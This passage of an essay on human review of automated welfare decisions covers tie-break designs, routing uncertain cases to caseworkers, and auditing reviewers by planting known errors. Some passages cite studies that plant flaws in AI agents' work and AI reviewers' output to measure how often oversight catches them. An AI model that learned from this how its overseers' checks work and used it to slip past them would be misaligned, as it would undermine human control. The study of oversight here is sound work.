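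The drawback is that people tend to stick to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. When people disagreed with the machine, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. Keeping their own answer protected them from bad advice, but most of the advice was good.

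Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the machine judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the machine's answer breaks the tie. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the machine's advice, and it needed a second person in about a fifth to a half of cases. The researchers simulated the process by combining answers that people had already given alone, so no office had worked this way. The same cases are often hard for both people and machines, and the second person sided with the machine in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right but rejected its answer in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong.

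That last figure could decide the matter for the welfare agency. Suppose its caseworkers are right nine times in ten when they judge alone. The first caseworker would object to 540 of the 600 wrong terminations and to 940 of the 9,400 correct ones. If the second caseworker's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the second would uphold 486 of the correct objections in the tie-break and only 94 of the mistaken ones. At the rates in Berger and colleagues' data, the second would uphold about 254 correct objections and 273 mistaken ones.

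If wrongly ending a payment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing one, the agency would do better without a tie-break. Letting a single objection keep a payment going would save 540 people from wrongly losing theirs, but would cause 940 overpayments. Counting each overpayment as one unit of harm, this reduces harm by a net 3,920 units, compared with about 2,010 with the tie-break, so the more accurate design would be worse for claimants.

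Having caseworkers judge each case before they see the software's answer also saves no time, because they have to read every file properly. The agency would still need its 5,000 hours, plus about 740 more if second caseworkers resolved the 1,480 disagreements.

### Which cases reach a person

An agency short of staff will want to send fewer cases to human reviewers. It can do this by letting the software grant claims but never refuse them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) builds this rule into a system for distributing humanitarian aid. The system can queue households for human review but cannot reject them. Nowak has trained it only on an invented population so far, so there is no evidence of how it would work in the field.

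Even when a machine cannot reject applicants, the order in which it queues them for review can have the same effect. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to rank rural households and find the poorest 29 percent, but missed 53 percent of the households it should have reached. If reviewers had worked down that ranking until the money ran out, the missed households would have received nothing, although no machine had rejected them. A rule against machine refusals therefore needs a deadline for reaching the end of the queue, or a reviewer who starts at the bottom. The rule works better for decisions to end disability payments, because the payments continue until somebody acts, so delay favours the claimant.

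Alternatively, the software can decide the cases with high confidence scores and send the rest to human reviewers. Suppose the 2,000 recommendations with the lowest scores contain 400 of the 600 mistakes made by the agency's software. Checking only those 2,000 would take 1,000 hours instead of 5,000, but reviewers would not see the other 200 mistakes.

When people review the cases that software is unsure about, how well this works depends on whether those are the cases it tends to get wrong. The software's accuracy doesn't measure that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. An agency that compared the two only on accuracy might end up needing about a third more reviewers.

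The most worrying mistakes are those the software makes with high confidence. The rule plainly covers the woman in intensive care, so the software would not flag her case as uncertain. Caseworkers should therefore also review a random sample of high-confidence cases. They would also have to avoid asking another program for help. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges are most likely to turn to language models in difficult cases, where the models may be most likely to fail.

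### Meeting the claimant and giving reasons

A caseworker who meets the claimant may learn things that no file contains, and the claimant can ask her to explain her decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes writing about human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system and neglecting whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Meeting the caseworker helps the claimant do both.

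There seems to be little direct evidence on whether meetings improve reviewed decisions, and the older evidence is discouraging. The college counsellors who interviewed students predicted their grades no better than an equation did. Charm or an accent may sway a caseworker. She could guard against this by writing down a provisional decision before the meeting and noting afterwards what changed her mind. These records would also show the agency whether meetings were worth their cost. Meetings don't help people who never appear, and in the Los Angeles court, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt cases.

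A caseworker who has to write her own reasons for a decision might find that she doesn't have any. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who decided how a case should end and then had a language model write the justification. The justification always supported the outcome the judge had chosen, so she could easily overlook errors that favored it. Nielsen and colleagues ask whether a judge who doesn't draft her own opinion is really deciding. But drafting takes time, and people can write respectable reasons for a decision they made on other grounds, as the judges in the war-crimes experiment apparently did.

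### What a refusal costs

A caseworker has less reason to override a system if doing so hurts her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that where managers measure staff by how much they get through, overriding a system should not harm their careers. Often the harm comes only from the extra time an override takes. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a memo, a caseworker who refuses will finish fewer files than her colleagues and look lazy. The agency could count hours instead of files, or require the same short explanation for an approval as for a refusal.

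If refusing took no effort, a caseworker who dislikes the software could reject its advice without thinking. The agency wants her to gain from being right. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override the advice and more often correct. But an agency usually can't pay for accuracy on real cases, because it rarely learns the right answer.

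The reviewer also has to be able to refuse in time to prevent the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if a system has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, it is only notifying the reviewer. If an agency stops someone's payments on Monday and sends the file to a caseworker on Thursday, what it has done is already partly irreversible, even if it can pay the arrears.

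If the claimant appeals, the case can go to someone who hasn't seen how it was first decided. The appeal officer will know that the claimant lost, but the agency can hide the software's estimate and the first caseworker's reasons until she has written down her own view. She then needs to read those reasons, because the claimant may be complaining about them. Not knowing how the case was first decided won't stop the same file from misleading her, as the 47 percent figure suggests. Letting her telephone the hospital would probably help more.

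### A test with court documents

Worledge and colleagues worked with judges and attorneys at the Los Angeles court to design an assistant for reviewing default judgments. For each legal requirement, a language model picks out the relevant passages, and the program checks that they appear in the documents. The screen shows a recommendation, a short explanation and the highlighted passages, and the reviewer decides. The designers chose quotations because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

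In a test of the assistant, 66 law students each reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than students without it. The gains were greatest when the answer was hard to find in long documents. Assisted students made 62 percent fewer errors when checking how much the debtor owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

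The students' contribution is less clear. Students using the assistant did one to three percentage points better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, a difference that could be due to chance, and slightly worse on the seventh.

Students working without the assistant still rejected 73 percent of the cases with defects serious enough for rejection. The court had rejected none of the requests in a random sample of 92, although six had such defects. The students had a checklist, which the court's procedure doesn't include, and more than twice as much time as the court. A court with no money for software could try the checklist first.

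Other research suggests that how a screen presents a model's work matters a good deal. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting parts of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Nielsen and colleagues object to chat windows for judges because a chat window shows one answer from one model and hides how much the answers vary. They propose showing several answers side by side, with the overlaps marked, and keeping a record of them.

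A better interface doesn't necessarily produce a better review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An agency that asked its caseworkers whether they liked such an interface would get misleadingly positive answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, so an agency has to test its own reviewers on its own files.

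### An audit of two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each handle 10,000 of the agency's recommendations and override 300 of them, or 3 percent. One reads the files carefully, and the other picks which to override at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong ones corrected, out of 600 | 240 | 18 |
| Correct ones spoiled, out of 9,400 | 60 | 282 |
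| Accuracy after review | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | about 40 | about 3 |

The software alone is right 94 percent of the time, so one reviewer improves on its accuracy and the other reduces it. Both have the same override rate, so a manager who looks only at that rate can't tell them apart.

Checking a small random sample of their approvals wouldn't help much, because real mistakes are too rare. The careful reviewer's 9,700 approvals include 360 mistakes, and the random reviewer's include 582. In a sample of 100, that is about four mistakes against six, a difference that luck could easily reverse.

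The auditor can solve this by slipping 100 files with known errors among the real ones. The careful reviewer catches about 40 of them, while the random reviewer catches about three. Luck could move the careful reviewer's total to 30 or 50, but the random reviewer would rarely catch more than seven, so the auditor is very unlikely to confuse the two.

A reviewer who overrode every recommendation would catch all 100, so the auditor also has to investigate some of the overrides. In samples of 50, about 40 of the careful reviewer's overrides would be right, compared with about three of the random reviewer's. This check needs no planted files, but it can't show how many mistakes a reviewer let through.

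The planted errors must resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems, which caught between 30 and 71 each. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People may also miss omissions, and an auditor who plants only wrong dates would not find out whether caseworkers notice that a letter is missing.

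The right fix depends on why a reviewer missed an error. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught a third of the wrong figures planted in financial summaries when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. Every wrong figure it missed was one it hadn't looked up. But people can also check and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked software with a planted fault that made it ignore refunds, and some ran a test that could have exposed the fault but still didn't fix it. The agency's caseworker may need more time if she never opened the document with the error, but more time won't help if she opened it and followed the software anyway.

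*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes that an auditor preparing such a test first establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy of the file, and then make one change to the file. The paper also recommends comparing ordinary conditions with conditions in which people know they should look for errors. Caseworkers may check files more carefully than usual on the day of an announced inspection.

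Such audits of people still seem uncommon, even where they would be easy to arrange. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI companies' own software agents and publishing the share that nobody catches. It says no comparable test of the human reviewers has been run or made public.

### Whether planting cases is fair

Planting test cases deceives the reviewers, though only mildly if they know about the practice. Airports tell their luggage screeners that software will sometimes insert the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screeners don't know which bags, but they have agreed to the job on those terms, and they find out immediately afterwards. A welfare agency could do the same. Secret tests would be harder to defend and would probably do lasting damage once discovered.

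A planted error must never harm a real claimant. If an auditor alters a real file and the caseworker approves the resulting recommendation, the payment system may stop the claimant's money unless something intercepts the order. Invented claimants are safer and avoid the question of whether real ones agreed to the use of their medical records. But they take a lot of work to make convincing, and caseworkers will learn to recognise bad ones.

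Testing reviewers with invented claimants takes time away from real ones. A hundred planted files take 50 hours to review, in which a caseworker could have checked 100 real files and perhaps found two or three of the six mistakes in them. That seems worth it to learn that another reviewer is overriding decisions at random, but it wouldn't be if nobody acted on the results.

Managers may be tempted to use the results to punish people. If the agency gives one caseworker nine minutes a file and then disciplines her for missing 60 planted errors, it is blaming her for its own staffing. The results should go first to whoever sets the workload. Caseworkers who fear the test may also begin to refuse anything that looks odd, which would raise their scores but turn some correct decisions into wrong ones.

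Susienka's argument also reveals a drawback of planting test files. A caseworker who has lain awake over a claimant and then learns the claimant never existed may be more guarded with the next one. If any file might be a test, she has a reason to think about her score instead of the person. Planting fewer files and promptly telling her which ones were planted would both help.

### Signs of conscience

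The audit measures how well reviewers correct errors, and a reviewer with no conscience could do that well. The AI reviewer with nine lookups caught every error. Each planted case must also have a known right answer, but conscience matters most where the rules give no answer or a bad one.

The audit can even count an act of conscience as a mistake. If a caseworker keeps paying the woman in intensive care, against a recommendation that was correct under the agency's rule, an auditor who applies the rule literally would count this as another correct recommendation wrongly overridden.

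An agency that wants to know whether caseworkers are using their conscience could start by looking at refusals on grounds that the software doesn't record. If a caseworker writes that the claimant's letters went to the home of a violent husband, and the system has no field for that, she has at least looked beyond what the software gave her. But prejudice can also lead to such refusals. The weaker bail judges also relied on things the software left out, and they made worse decisions as a result. Someone would have to read the refusals and check whether the caseworker could defend her reason openly and whether she applied it to the next claimant in the same position.

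Another possible sign is that caseworkers challenge the rule itself. A caseworker who keeps the payment going for one woman in hospital may also write to the policy office to say that the rule is wrong. The agency could count these letters and, more usefully, count how many received an answer. A low number of letters is hard to interpret, because the rules may be good or caseworkers may have learned that nobody replies. If managers set a target for challenges, caseworkers will write letters to meet it, and the letters will no longer be a useful sign.

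Both signs concern the power to refuse. Conscience also includes holding oneself to account, and the best evidence of that may be a caseworker who reopens one of her own decisions when nobody has complained. Records could easily show that she reopened it, but not whether she did so from conscience or anxiety. An overworked caseworker might also want to reopen a decision and never have the time.

Refusing at some personal sacrifice is usually stronger evidence of conscience than refusing without one. For the claimants' sake, the agency should make refusal safe, but the safer it becomes, the less the agency can learn about a caseworker from a refusal. It would still be perverse to keep punishing refusals to find out which caseworkers are brave.

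The auditor could also plant cases in which the rule is clear but the result is plainly unjust, and see which caseworkers hesitate. This comes closest to a direct test, but somebody has to decide which results are plainly unjust, and they could be wrong. An auditor in Huckleberry Finn's town would have given the highest score to anyone who reported a runaway slave. The agency could have claimants' representatives help choose the cases and leave out any on which reasonable people disagree, but a caseworker's own judgment may matter most in those cases.

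These signs are little help in judging a caseworker who shows none of them. She might be willing to approve anything. She might equally work under fair rules, with software that is usually right, and never have had a case she thought it wrong to approve.
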